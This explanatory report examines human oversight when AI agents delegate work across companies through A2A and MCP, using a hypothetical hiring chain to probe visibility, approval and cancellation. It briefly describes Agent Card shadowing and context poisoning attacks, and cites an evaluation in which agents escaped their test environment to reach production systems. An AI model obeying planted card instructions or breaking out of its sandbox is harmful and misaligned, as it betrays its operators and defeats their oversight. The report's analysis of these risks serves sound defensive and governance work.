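# Human oversight when AI agents call other companies' agents

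## How one company's agent hands work to another's

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works from a goal rather than from instructions as older software did. *Explaining agentic AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the software breaks the goal into steps, uses outside tools to carry them out, and keeps working without a person's approval for each action. A company that runs an agent normally makes a person or team, the overseer, responsible for watching it and stepping in when it goes wrong. While the agent works inside the company, with the company's own tools and data, the overseer can at least in principle read its logs, change its permissions and switch it off.

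Since 2025, open standards have let an agent pass part of its job to another company's agent, which can pass work on again. Each delegation is called a hop, and a series of hops is a chain. The company that delegates is the calling firm, and its agent is the calling agent. The company that accepts the request is the receiving firm, and its agent is the remote agent. An overseer at the calling firm cannot read the remote agent's logs, control its permissions or shut it off unless the two companies have arranged for this.

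### Calling a tool and delegating a task

Companies have called each other's software for decades through application programming interfaces (APIs). The caller names a function, supplies its inputs, such as an address to look up or a card to charge, and knows in advance what sort of answer will come back. People who build agents still value that predictability. In AdExchanger's *How Does Agentic Buying Work In CTV?*, Jules Minvielle, whose startup Olyzon connects advertising platforms, says his company links to many partners through APIs because they return consistent, repeatable results. He adds that talking to another agent is different.

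Unlike a tool call, which mostly moves data, delegating to a remote agent moves decisions to another company, because the agent receives a goal and chooses the method itself. Google's *How A2A is Building a World of Collaborative Agents* gives the example of FoldRun, an agent that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. When a researcher's agent sends it a protein sequence, FoldRun picks one of three prediction models to suit the molecule and adjusts its settings according to its confidence in the prediction. Neither the researcher nor the researcher's agent makes those choices. A remote agent can also come back with questions, work for hours or days, and bring in further agents unknown to the calling firm.

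Two open standards roughly follow this division. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in late 2024, standardises how an agent uses a tool or data source. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) standardises how one agent delegates work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) stresses that the protocol assumes the calling agent cannot look inside the remote one.

### A hiring chain

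Suppose an employer needs a software engineer. A hiring manager gives the employer's hiring agent a job listing, a location and a set of skills. The hiring agent asks a recruiting firm's agent for candidates. That agent finds several and, before returning a shortlist, asks a screening firm's agent to run background checks on them. Each of the three agents runs on a language model that yet another company supplies.

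The example extends one from Google's April 2025 announcement of A2A, *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025). In the original, the manager's agent works with other specialised agents to find candidates, the manager has it schedule interviews, and another agent helps with background checks after the interviews. The announcement did not specify which companies ran the other agents. SiliconANGLE's report on the launch (2025) placed some of them at staffing firms and suggested that the background checks might involve another agent platform.

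The extended version differs in two ways that make oversight harder. First, the recruiting firm engages the screening firm, so the employer depends on a company it has no contract with and may not know by name. Second, the check comes before the employer has seen the candidate, so an error can eliminate her before anyone at the employer knows she applied.

| Party | In the hiring chain | What it does |
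|---|---|---|
| User | The hiring manager | Sets the goal and reads the result |
| Calling firm | The employer; at the second hop, the recruiting firm | Runs the agent that sends the request |
| Receiving firm | The recruiting firm; at the second hop, the screening firm | Runs the agent that accepts the request and decides how to fulfil it |
| Model provider | The companies whose language models the three agents use | Supplies the model and sets the terms for its use |
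| Platform or protocol operator | The cloud companies that host the agents; the foundation that maintains A2A | Runs the servers, or publishes the specification |

The recruiting firm appears twice because it answers to the employer and gives orders to the screening firm. Most companies in the middle of a longer chain will be in that position. The last row covers two different kinds of organization. A cloud company that hosts an agent controls the machine the agent runs on, while the foundation behind A2A only publishes rules. A2A has no central operator, as Rijo notes in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026), so there is no single point where somebody could hold up all requests. The EU AI Act divides the same companies differently, into providers and deployers. The candidates appear in the chain only as data.

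### From Google's protocol to a foundation's

An A2A exchange begins with an Agent Card, a public file in which the receiving firm lists its agent's operator, skills, address and login requirements. The calling agent reads the card and sends a message. It gets back either an immediate answer or a task, a unit of work with its own identifier and a state such as "working" or "completed". Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, point out that a calling agent can fetch a card, read it and decide whether to use the service without any human review. In the hiring chain, the employer's staff might only supply a list of addresses or a registry, and the agent would choose the recruiting firm from it.

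Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 with more than 50 partner companies, and in June gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) lists Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as founding the new project with Google. IBM merged its competing standard, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), into A2A in August 2025. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, followed on 12 March 2026. Ghumare warns that almost every guide from 2025 is now wrong in its details, so claims about what A2A can or cannot do may be out of date.

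In August 2026 the A2A project moved again, to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation and already housed MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation had more than 250 members, up from fewer than 40 at its launch in December 2025, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). Companies that sell competing agents thus share the upkeep of A2A and MCP. By November the stable version of A2A was 1.0.1.

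### How much delegation crosses company lines

A2A's backers most often cite the number of organisations that support it. In April 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that more than 150 organisations supported the standard and that companies in supply chain, financial services, insurance and IT operations had it in production, but it named none of those companies. Declaring support also takes little commitment, and the original partner list was full of software vendors and consultancies with agents or advice to sell. It is also unclear whether the number is still rising. The blog post *MCP vs A2A in 2026* says it reached 150 in July 2025, and A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) still gave it as "over 150" thirteen months later.

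Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected only 310 Agent Cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. Cards are far more common but still rare among firms that offer APIs, which one would expect to adopt them early. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) reports cards from 65 of 22,341 catalogued organisations, about one in 344, and only ten of the 65 published a card that a standard-compliant client could read. The undated catalogue page *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* gives higher figures, 421 providers with a card and 258 that conform to the specification. I would rely on the first figure more than the second.

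 The catalogue marks a card down for containing a field called `supportedInterfaces`, and version 1.0 requires that field.

Card counts are a rough measure. Business partners can exchange cards privately or configure the connection by hand, so a public search misses these connections. A published card shows that an agent is open to requests, but not whether anyone sends them. A still lower figure circulated in November 2026, when Rijo claimed in an illustration caption that only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A. The caption doesn't identify the 22 firms or define what counts as use, so the number can't support a conclusion.

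Practitioners' accounts are consistent with limited use. In TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards*, Mohamed Khalfallah of the consultancy Emerton Data says his firm is a heavy user of MCP but not yet of A2A, because its clients automate one process at a time. Matthias Zieger of the software company Digital.ai says big enterprises are "still in the very early phases" and are looking for individual use cases.

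Much of the current use of A2A probably stays inside one company. Google vice president Rao Surapaneni told Axios that Google began by assuming customers were deploying agents from several suppliers and needed them to work together. On a panel covered in The Information's *Panel Recap*, he recommended MCP for a single department with full access to its data and A2A for crossing "silos", and two departments of the same company can be silos. Gary Lerhaupt of Salesforce described a similar case to TechTarget, in which large customers want to connect their many separate Salesforce installations. The agents in these cases may come from several vendors, but unlike the employer in the hiring chain, the company using them has an account with each vendor, and its management can order all the agents to stop.

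Advertising is the best-documented trade for delegation between firms, and its buyers and sellers were separate companies long before they had agents. The French pharmaceutical group Pierre Fabre piloted a US television campaign for a skincare brand in which Olyzon's buyer agents dealt with seller agents from another company, Swivel, according to EMARKETER's *Agentic ad buying takes shape as standards and expectations emerge*. Those agents used the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP), which ad-tech companies developed from MCP. A count of A2A cards would not include this pilot. The pilot also shows that the division between MCP as a protocol for tools and A2A as a protocol for agents is not strict in practice.

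Handoffs between companies' agents are at an early stage even in advertising. The chief technology officer of the ad-tech company Adform told Rijo (2026), in *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*, that this was true of both AdCP and its rival AAMP. Benjamin Masse, board president of the trade group that promotes AdCP, said everybody is "testing" in Marketing Brew's *Agentic advertising trade group debuts board amid broader industry adoption*. Digiday's *58% of ad execs expect agentic buying to hit scale* reports on a survey of 50 European advertising executives by the trade body IAB Europe. Of the 47 whose organisations use AI, 36 had either no agentic system in daily operation or one that people still direct or plan alongside. The 58% in the headline expect operational use or scale within a year, which is a forecast from a small sample of people in the business.

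There is still a commercial reason to take the forecast seriously. Adform's technology chief estimates that a custom deal integration with a sell-side advertising platform takes 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 on a shared standard. Savings of that size would give companies in other industries a reason to connect their agents too. But companies have little practical experience so far with overseeing agents that work across company lines, so much of the evidence has to come from specifications, contracts, laboratory tests and the occasional incident.

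### What an effective intervention requires

An intervention is effective if it stops or changes an action before the harm is done. Suppose the screening firm's agent confuses a candidate with another woman of the same name who has a fraud conviction. It reports the conviction, the recruiting firm's agent drops the candidate, and the employer receives a shortlist of five people instead of six.

To prevent this, an overseer must be able to see the action and understand it. The hiring manager sees five plausible names and no sign that a check removed anyone. A log entry that reads "background check failed" would show her that one had, but someone would still have to compare dates of birth with the court record to find the mistake.

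The overseer also needs authority to give the order that the other side will recognise. The employer can instruct the recruiting firm under their contract. But the screening firm works for the recruiting firm, so its staff would have good reason to refuse an instruction from the employer, a company they do not know. Finally, the overseer needs a way to get a command to the agent while the task is running, or at least to get a correction through before the job goes to somebody else.

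One person must have all four, or they must be shared among people who can reach each other fast enough. Companies can easily mistake having one for having the rest. Julie Linn Teigland of the professional services firm EY asked in TechTarget, "I can have transparency, but do I have control?" She was talking only about agents in different departments of a single company. In the hiring chain, the four are split among widely separated people. The screening firm's staff have the authority and the means to correct the report, but no reason to suspect it. The candidate would recognise the error at once, but nobody has shown her the report.

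## What each company's overseer can see

Unless the two firms have arranged something more, the employer's overseer learns about the recruiting firm's agent only through A2A. The overseer can see the Agent Card before the work starts, the task record during the work, and the result.

### The Agent Card

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires a card to give the agent's name, a description, a version number, the addresses where it takes requests, the formats it handles, its technical capabilities and its skills. The operator's name is optional. A skill is a short description with tags and perhaps some sample requests, so the recruiting firm might list "candidate search" with the sample "find backend engineers in Lisbon". The card has no field for the model behind the agent, the tools it uses, how often it makes mistakes or which other firms it hires. An agent can offer callers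 that log in an extended card with extra skills or details such as usage limits, but the specification doesn't require the extended card to include any of those missing items.

The card is also the receiving firm's description of itself, and an attacker can forge one. Ghumare relays two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks described. In shadowing, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so requests go to the wrong place. In context poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions or sample requests, which the calling agent's model reads as part of its prompt.

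An operator can guard against tampering by signing the card. It puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order, and computes a signature over that text with a private key. The calling agent puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has altered an address or a skill since the card was signed, the check fails. Signing is optional, though, and the specification only recommends that callers check signatures.

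Ghumare points out that a signature can show that a card hasn't been altered since it was signed, but not who signed it. A forger can sign a fake card with their own key, and the signature may even include the web address where the caller should fetch that key. The employer has to learn from another source which key belongs to the recruiting firm. Even a genuine card with a valid signature can exaggerate what the agent does well.

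### From request to shortlist

The only required part of a request is the message, which can hold text, files or structured data. Here it holds the job listing, the location and the skills. Each message has a role, either "user" or "agent", but "user" only means that the message came from the calling side, so it doesn't identify the hiring manager. Login credentials travel separately, in the headers of the web request, and may identify only the employer's software. The request has no dedicated field for the employer to forbid further delegation or ask for a list of rejected candidates. The hiring agent can write such a condition into the text, but the recruiting firm's agent might not follow it.

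The recruiting firm's agent then chooses whether to create a task. If it replies with a single message instead, an overseer has no task to follow. A task's state may come with a short note and a timestamp, but the state "working" can mean anything from searching a database to waiting for the screening firm.

The employer may see even less while the work is going on. Ghumare warns developers that, by default, the call does not return until the task has ended or needs something from the caller. The calling agent can instead ask for the call to return immediately and check back at intervals. It can also receive updates over an open connection or at its own web address, if the recruiting firm's agent supports either method.

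Notes attached to these updates are unreliable for important information, because a caller that loses its connection may miss some, and the remote agent decides which ones to keep in the task's history. Under the specification, developers should not rely on messages to deliver critical information. If the recruiting firm's agent reports "one candidate removed after background check" in a status note, the hiring manager may never see it.

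Finished work arrives as an artifact, which needs an identifier and some content. A list of five names is enough content, so the recruiting firm's agent doesn't have to explain where the names came from or who was dropped.

### Opaque execution

The remote agent's plan, reasoning, memory, tools and model all stay inside the receiving firm by design. One of A2A's guiding principles is opaque execution, which means that agents work together based on the skills they declare and the information they exchange, without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans or tools.

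The employer also cannot see any further delegation by the recruiting firm's agent. The task record has no field for subtasks. The background check is a separate task on the screening firm's server, with the recruiting firm as the client, and a server may show callers only the tasks they have permission to see. If someone at the employer obtained the background check's identifier and asked the screening firm's agent about it, the agent should answer that it found no such task, as it would for an identifier that never existed. The rule is meant to stop outsiders from probing for other clients' work, but it also stops the employer from confirming that a check took place.

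IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* lists intellectual property and data privacy as the benefits of opacity. The recruiting firm's ranking method and choice of suppliers are a large part of what it sells, and an employer that could read every step might copy the method or hire the screening firm directly. The privacy argument is probably stronger. The recruiting firm's agent may look at hundreds of people who never make the shortlist, and the screening firm's agent reads court records about strangers who share a candidate's name. A full log would send all of that to the employer, which doesn't need it.

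But although the principle doesn't require agents to share these things, firms are free to agree to share more. The employer could ask how many candidates a background check removed, and on what grounds, without learning anything about the ranking method. Trade secrecy is a decent reason to withhold a formula, but a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that a named candidate was removed because of a fraud conviction.

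### Who sees what in the hiring chain

The table applies if the firms have added nothing to standard A2A, each firm sends only what the task needs, and the model providers run the models on their own servers.

| Party | First hop: employer to recruiting firm | Second hop: recruiting firm to screening firm |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Its own request, the recruiting firm's card, the task's state, the five names | Nothing |
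| Recruiting firm | The job listing, the employer's login, its own agent's search and ranking | Its own request, the screening firm's card, the task's state, the finished report |
| Screening firm | Nothing | The candidate's details, the recruiting firm's login, its own agent's search of court records |
| Employer's model provider | The text that the hiring agent runs through the model, such as the request and the shortlist | Nothing |
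| Recruiting firm's model provider | The job listing and the candidates the agent compares | The request for a check and the report that comes back |
| Screening firm's model provider | Nothing | The candidate's details and the court records the agent compares |

Only the recruiting firm and its model provider handle material from both hops. The provider holds more of the relevant text than the employer does, but it has no particular reason to check that text for a mistaken identity and may have promised the recruiting firm not to look at it at all. If the firm runs a model on its own servers, no outside provider handles the material.

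Neither the employer nor the screening firm can see the other's part of the process. The screening firm's staff see a name and a request for a check. They don't see which job is at stake, or that the recruiting firm's agent will drop the candidate based on their report without asking anyone. If they knew that, they might take more care over a doubtful match.

### Eon's experience

Rachel Neriya Schifter of Eon, a cloud data company that runs A2A in production, described two of these gaps in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026). Eon's assistant, Buzz, passes each question to a suitable specialist agent. About twenty specialists run inside the same service as Buzz, but Eon had to move some out, including one that holds production credentials Buzz should not have and one that manages the definitions behind customers' data. Buzz now reaches these over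 A2A.

The protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking. Eon needed it because "active customer" can mean different things to different teams and regions, so the right answer depends on who is asking. Eon's engineers put the user's identity into the context ID, a field meant for grouping related messages. The remote agent extracts the identity and reads the data catalogue with that user's access token. Schifter warns that this works because Eon owns both agents. Version 1.0 of A2A advises callers not to supply their own context ID unless they understand how the other side will process it. A recruiting firm's agent would have no reason to look for a hiring manager's name in that field or to trust a name it found there.

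Eon's bigger problem was provenance, the record of where an answer came from. Schifter gives the example "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week". A colleague who reads that sentence can't check the number, because they can't tell which data the agent used or what it counted as success. Eon wrote its own A2A extension, which sends a structured "DataContext" envelope with the text.

Eon built the agents at both ends. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this singular governance, meaning that one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system alone. An Eon engineer who doubts an answer can in principle open the logs on both sides and change either agent. The employer in the hiring chain can do neither, so Eon's account probably understates the difficulty between firms. The account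 also covers only one company's experience with the older version 0.3, although version 1.0 still has no dedicated field for the person asking.

### Traces, signed logs and provenance

The easiest remedy is a shared reference number. Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* recommends that calling and remote agents use distributed tracing. The calling agent puts a trace identifier in the header of its request, and every agent that handles the work records its steps under that identifier and passes it on. *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, a newer version of the guide, adds that both sides should log the task identifier and the trace details for troubleshooting and auditing. Someone who later collects the logs can put the steps in order.

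Splunk, which sells monitoring software, documents an example in which one agent plans and delegates, another does the research, and a single trace shows the steps of both. However, both agents run in the same script and report to the same Splunk project. In the hiring chain, the trace entries would be spread across three companies' systems, and knowing the trace identifier would not entitle the employer to see the other two companies' entries. The recruiting firm's agent would also have to forward the identifier. If it starts a new trace for the background check, the employer's trace will not include that check. Ghumare adds that developers typically instrument each layer of such a system separately, and that tracing is optional in A2A's software kits.

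Signed logs address a different worry, that a firm might rewrite its records after a complaint. If the screening firm signs each entry and includes in it a digest of the previous one, anyone who already holds the latest digest can detect whether an earlier entry has been changed or removed. But signing doesn't make the log accurate or complete. If the agent confused two women, the log would contain a signed record of the wrong conviction, and an event the agent never logged would leave no gap. The A2A specification recommends audit trails for sensitive operations but sets no common format and gives callers no right to read them. Any duty to keep logs has to come from law or contract.

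Provenance extensions come closest to helping someone find the error itself. A2A lets an agent declare an extension in its card, and callers opt in when they send a request. An example in the specification attaches sources to a research summary, giving each source's title, web address, access date and relevant passage. A similar extension for background checks could attach the court record, along with the birth dates from the record and from the candidate. A person at the recruiting firm could then quickly see that the dates don't match.

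However, the receiving firm decides whether to offer such an extension and can mark it as required for callers. The employer has no equivalent setting to demand one, so its main option is to use a different firm. The employer also gains little from the extension unless the recruiting firm passes the details on with the shortlist.

*Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal for chains that cross organisations. Each agent would get a verifiable identity based on a certificate authority's signature, and cryptographic records would show which agent started which. An employer with access to these records could at least discover that a screening firm was involved. Access tokens can carry a similar list of who acted for whom. Trujillo submitted the draft as an individual, and it expires in March 2027 unless renewed. Even if firms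 adopted the proposal, it would show who took part in the background check but not whether they checked the right person.

### Oversight by attestation

With all these methods, the employer must still collect records from companies it may not know. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes that each firm monitor the next one in the chain and attest to what that firm did. In the hiring chain, the recruiting firm would monitor the screening firm and give the employer a statement about the checks. This fits the contracts, since each firm answers to the one that engaged it. It also preserves most of the opacity that makes firms willing to take part, and the employer deals with only one company.

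A careful and honest recruiting firm could tell the employer a good deal. It might report in the statement that six candidates went to screening, one failed, and a person checked her details against the court record.

Suppose the recruiting firm is careless. Its system confirms only that six reports came back on time and in the right format, then attests that all the background checks were complete. The employer receives a true statement with a valid signature, but the file still contains the wrong woman's conviction. Unless the statement has to specify what the recruiting firm looked at, the employer can't tell whether the firm read the reports or just counted them. An automated monitor could easily do no more than count them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that today's agents tend to carry out any request that doesn't trip a safety rule, so each agent in a longer chain may act as "an unthinking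 router" and pass subtle errors along.

A dishonest recruiting firm can attest to checks it never ordered, or omit that the screening firm passed the work to a cheaper provider. The employer can be certain only that the recruiting firm made the statement. A signed lie is still good evidence in a dispute, and the prospect of a dispute may keep firms honest, but neither helps the candidate while the job is still open.

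The employer could ask for the screening firm's own signed reports, passed along unchanged. The recruiting firm could not edit a report without invalidating its signature, but it could still withhold one. The employer would notice a missing report only if it knew how many candidates there had been, and that number also comes from the recruiting firm. The employer therefore needs a way to get information without going through the recruiting firm, such as an auditor or the right to ask the screening firm about a random sample of checks. Both would require terms that go beyond the employer's contract with the recruiting firm.

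Longer chains of firms make the problem worse. If each middle firm independently notices a genuine fault and passes on the warning nine times out of ten, the employer learns of 90% of the faults at the far end when there is one middle firm, and about 73% when there are three. Real firms could do better or worse, and they may not fail independently if they all use the same model for monitoring.

Attestation is also least needed, and easiest to trust, when the result is easy to check. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish tasks by how hard it is to verify the result, and give mathematical proofs as an example of work that can be checked automatically. The firm at the start of the chain can check a proof itself, however many companies handled it. A background check is much harder for the employer to verify without repeating it, so the employer has to rely on the recruiting firm's word, even though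 that firm has the most room to be careless when its work is hard to check.

### Seeing in time and reconstructing later

Most of these remedies help people work out afterwards what happened. A trace identifier lets an investigator line up three sets of logs, and a signature lets her check whether anyone has changed them. Both are useful when the candidate complains a month later, provided the records still exist. A2A sets no minimum period for keeping tasks and allows servers to delete finished ones. Ghumare notes that the default task store in the software kits is in memory, so a restart wipes it. People also have to be able to read the records that remain, and Reid and colleagues list communication between agents that "drifts beyond human legibility" among the failures they examine.

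To save the candidate's chance at the job, somebody has to see the conviction and doubt it before the employer fills the post. That person needs less information, but needs it sooner. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring. On a continuous feed, a hiring manager would mostly see the word "working". A weekly summary could arrive after the interviews. An alert sent whenever a background check is about to remove a candidate, with the two dates of birth attached, would reach a person while the mistake was still easy to fix. The recruiting firm would have to set up this alert, since its agent receives the report and drops the candidate.

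## Pausing, asking a person and cancelling across companies

Someone at the recruiting firm who gets an alert about a background check still has to pause the work, part of which is running on another company's server. The only command A2A gives a calling firm for stopping a remote agent is a request to cancel a task, and it has no command for pausing one. However, a remote agent can pause itself to ask for something, and its request can be passed back along the chain until it reaches a person.

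### Who can change a task's state

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives a task eight possible states, apart from a placeholder for an unknown one.

| State | What it means | Who brings it about |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The remote agent has acknowledged the task | The remote agent, after the calling agent's message |
| Working | The remote agent is processing the task | The remote agent |
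| Input required | The remote agent needs more information | The remote agent; the caller's answer lets it go on |
| Authorization required | The remote agent needs a permission or a credential | The remote agent; somebody else has to grant it |
| Completed | The task finished successfully | The remote agent |
| Failed | The task ended with an error | The remote agent |
| Rejected | The remote agent won't do the work, which it may decide at the start or later | The remote agent |
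| Canceled | The task ended before completion | The remote agent; the caller can ask for it |

The remote agent makes all these changes. The calling agent can only prompt some of them, by sending a message, answering a question or asking for a cancellation. The last four states are terminal, so a task that reaches one accepts no more messages and cannot resume. The two "required" states are interrupted states. The A2A Project's *Life of a Task* describes the agent as processing a task until the task reaches an interrupted or terminal state.

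Suppose the hiring manager has a doubt about the search and wants to pause it for an hour while she makes a phone call. Her agent can send "please wait" to the running task, but a remote agent doesn't have to accept messages while it is working, and the protocol doesn't require it to obey them. Her other option is to cancel the search and start over later. People with a mild doubt need an easy way to pause the work and resume it. Without one, many will probably let it continue.

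### How a request for approval climbs the chain

Suppose the screening firm's agent has found the fraud conviction and is trying to get the full court file, which would show the convicted woman's date of birth. The court releases files only with the prospective employer's permission. The agent sets its background-check task to "authorization required". It must attach a message explaining what it needs, unless the firms have settled the details some other way.

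The recruiting firm's agent receives the request because it is the client for this task. It can reply to negotiate, correct or refuse the request, take the matter to a person or another service, or grant the permission itself if it can. Because it is also working on a task for the employer, section 7.6.2 of the specification allows it to move that task to "authorization required" too. The employer's hiring agent then asks the hiring manager, and two tasks on two companies' servers wait for her answer.

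This upward step is optional. The recruiting firm's agent could instead ask one of the firm's account managers, who might say yes to keep the order moving, and the employer would never learn that anyone had asked.

A question that does reach the hiring manager may have lost its meaning on the way, since each agent writes its own explanation. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, documents an authorization request that reads "To continue this task, additional authorization is required." That sentence doesn't give a person enough information to make a sensible decision. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post from an open-source project that builds identity tools for agents, argues that the approver needs both the goal she delegated and the specific action an agent now wants to take. The hiring manager knows the goal, but she will learn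 the action only if two agents pass on the words "court file" and the reason for wanting it.

Her permission normally takes a different route from the question. The specification requires agents to receive credentials outside the A2A conversation unless the firms have agreed otherwise, because a credential sent back through the chain would be exposed to every agent on the way. So the hiring manager might get a link to a secure form on the screening firm's website. This protects the credential, but she has to trust a link from a company she may never have heard of, which people are taught not to do in security training.

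The screening firm's agent may start work again as soon as it has the permission, without waiting for a message from the recruiting firm, so the agents in between may not notice. The specification warns callers about this and advises them to keep an update channel open or check the task at intervals. Until the agents in between learn of the change, the employer's screen can still show the task as waiting for approval after the screening firm has opened the court file.

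### What a "yes" covers

The hiring manager has agreed to the release of one court file. Her agreement may or may not cover a second file on the same candidate, or files on the other five candidates. She may assume that her permission ends when the job is filled, and she may want to withdraw it before then.

A2A does not define the "scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of an approval (section 7.6.4, quoted by AGNTCY). An agent must not treat a change in the task's state as permission in itself, or assume that a credential it obtained during the pause covers later messages on the same task. In August 2026, AGNTCY described this section as part of the working draft, while the released version was 1.0.1, so the wording could still change.

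Under the draft, an approval's meaning has to come from the agent's own implementation, the credential issuer or an A2A extension. If the employer and the recruiting firm have made no arrangement, the screening firm that asked for the hiring manager's permission may also determine, through its software, what that permission covers.

AGNTCY sketches a narrower kind of approval, a signed credential that names one action, one resource and one task and then expires. Its service does not issue such credentials yet. With such a credential, software could check whether a request is for the named court file, but not whether opening the file helps to find a good engineer. AGNTCY treats the goal as background for the person who decides.

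The specification's rules for these requests set no deadline either. AGNTCY's own approval tool uses a short timer. When an agent tries to use a tool that an administrator has marked as needing approval, the service holds the call and notifies a registered device, showing the calling agent, the agent being called and the tool requested. An engineer with a phone at hand can answer in time, but a hiring manager in a meeting would miss the deadline. AGNTCY therefore proposes using its own rule to decide when a person must approve, and A2A's paused state to pass the question between companies and wait as long as necessary for the answer.

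### Who decides when to ask

In the basic A2A procedure, the remote agent decides whether its next step needs permission. The pause is therefore useful for steps that the agent or its developers recognised in advance as beyond its authority, but it does little to prevent mistakes. For example, if an agent confuses two women with the same name without detecting the error, it has no reason to ask anyone before reporting a conviction, because such reports are part of its ordinary job.

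An agent may also bypass a limit instead of stopping. AGNTCY cites an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents with a legitimate task broke out of their test environment and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A receiving firm can take some of the decision away from its agent. The MuleSoft policy runs in a gateway, software that handles requests before they reach the agent, and returns "authorization required" whenever a request lacks a second access token. But this rule responds to a missing token, so a request with the right token can still lead to a harmful action.

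Rules about particular actions are harder to enforce on requests between two firms. An MCP request names the tool the agent wants to use, so an administrator can write a rule for that name. AGNTCY points out that an A2A request has no field for the skill or operation the caller wants, so the remote agent works it out from the text. The recruiting firm therefore can't simply set its gateway to hold every request for a criminal-record search. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which callers declare the operation. The remote agent would use the declaration only to limit what the caller may do, since otherwise a caller could claim powers it doesn't have. Nobody has registered such an extension so far.

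The screening firm could adopt a simpler remedy internally by holding every report that contains a conviction until a member of staff has compared the dates of birth. That rule would have caught the mistake in the example because it applies to every report with a conviction, regardless of how confident the agent is.

### Asking another company's agent to stop

Suppose a colleague tells the hiring manager that the screening firm has been mixing people up, and the manager wants to stop the search. The hiring agent sends the recruiting firm's agent a CancelTask request with the task's identifier. The recruiting firm's server must first check that the caller has access to that task. Its agent then tries to cancel the task and returns it in its updated state, but according to the specification, "success is not guaranteed".

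The hiring agent might not have a task identifier to send with a cancel request. The receiving firm's server creates the identifier, and a caller that made an ordinary blocking call doesn't get it until the reply arrives. While waiting, the caller can look for the identifier by listing its running tasks. If the remote agent is preparing a plain message instead of a task, the caller has nothing to cancel under the protocol.

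The employer also can't find out from the Agent Card whether cancellation will work. The card shows whether an agent supports streaming and push notifications, but it has no entry for cancelling. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* qualifies its description of the cancel command with the words "If supported". An employer that wants to know has to ask before it delegates or, better, start a harmless task and try to cancel it.

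The replies leave a good deal open.

| Reply to CancelTask | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| The task, now "canceled" | The remote agent has ended the task in its own records |
| The task, still "working" | The agent has not stopped, or has not stopped yet |
| "Task not cancelable" | The task had already ended, or had reached a stage at which the agent can't stop it |
| "Task not found" | The identifier is wrong, the caller has no access, or the server has deleted the task |

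A worried overseer may well send the command twice, which is safe because repeating it has no further effect. But if the first request worked and the server has since deleted the task, the second may return "task not found", the same reply she would get for a mistyped identifier.

Each CancelTask request names a single task. To stop forty searches at the recruiting firm, the employer must send forty requests and read forty replies. The request has no dedicated field for a reason. The caller can give a reason in free-form metadata, but the remote agent may have no instructions for reading it, so the recruiting firm can't easily tell a hiring manager who has dropped a vacancy from one who suspects that the background checks are wrong. In the second case, the firm ought to keep the records and look at other clients' candidates too.

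### Whether the next company stops too

The employer can't cancel the background check, because it has no access to that task. Only the recruiting firm can ask the screening firm to stop.

The specification's rules for CancelTask cover only the task named in the request. They include no instruction for a remote agent to cancel tasks it has opened with other agents. The rules on approval describe how an agent in the middle can pass a question up to its own client, but they include no matching procedure for passing a cancellation down to other agents.

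A well-built recruiting agent would forward the cancellation anyway, but it would have to choose what to tell the employer while waiting for the screening firm. That firm might take a minute to answer, or reply that its task is not cancelable. A2A has no "canceling" state for this wait. If the recruiting agent reports "canceled" at once, the employer learns only that the recruiting firm has accepted the instruction. If it leaves the task as "working" until the screening firm confirms, the employer may think nobody has reacted.

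So "canceled" is poor evidence that work has stopped further down the chain, and it also ends the employer's updates. Under the specification, a stream of updates closes when a task reaches a terminal state, and the caller can't open a new one for that task. Google Cloud likewise tells callers to expect no more updates after a successful cancellation. If the screening firm's agent keeps searching court records for another ten minutes, the employer will hear nothing, just as if the agent had stopped.

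BIAN's *Integration Guide* describes the same weakness in systems where one agent directs several others. If the directing agent is compromised or loses its authority, the guide warns, nothing stops the others at once: "Each has to be hunted down individually." BIAN is promoting its own protocol, which withdraws the other agents' credentials together with the directing agent's, as the answer, but its description of the problem fits the hiring chain well. If the recruiting firm's agent has crashed, or is itself the problem, the employer's command never reaches the screening firm.

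The firms could agree in advance on a stronger meaning for "canceled". The recruiting firm might promise to use the state only once every task it has opened for the job has ended, and to name any that it couldn't stop. The employer would still have to trust the recruiting firm to report this accurately.

### Cancellation in MCP

If the screening firm's agent looks up court records through an MCP tool, the last part of the cancellation runs under a different standard. MCP calls were originally short, and the client waited for the result. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Handle Long-Running MCP Tool Calls with the Tasks Extension* explains how the July 2026 revision of MCP handles longer tasks. The server returns a reference to a task, and the client checks the task at intervals until its status is completed, failed or cancelled.

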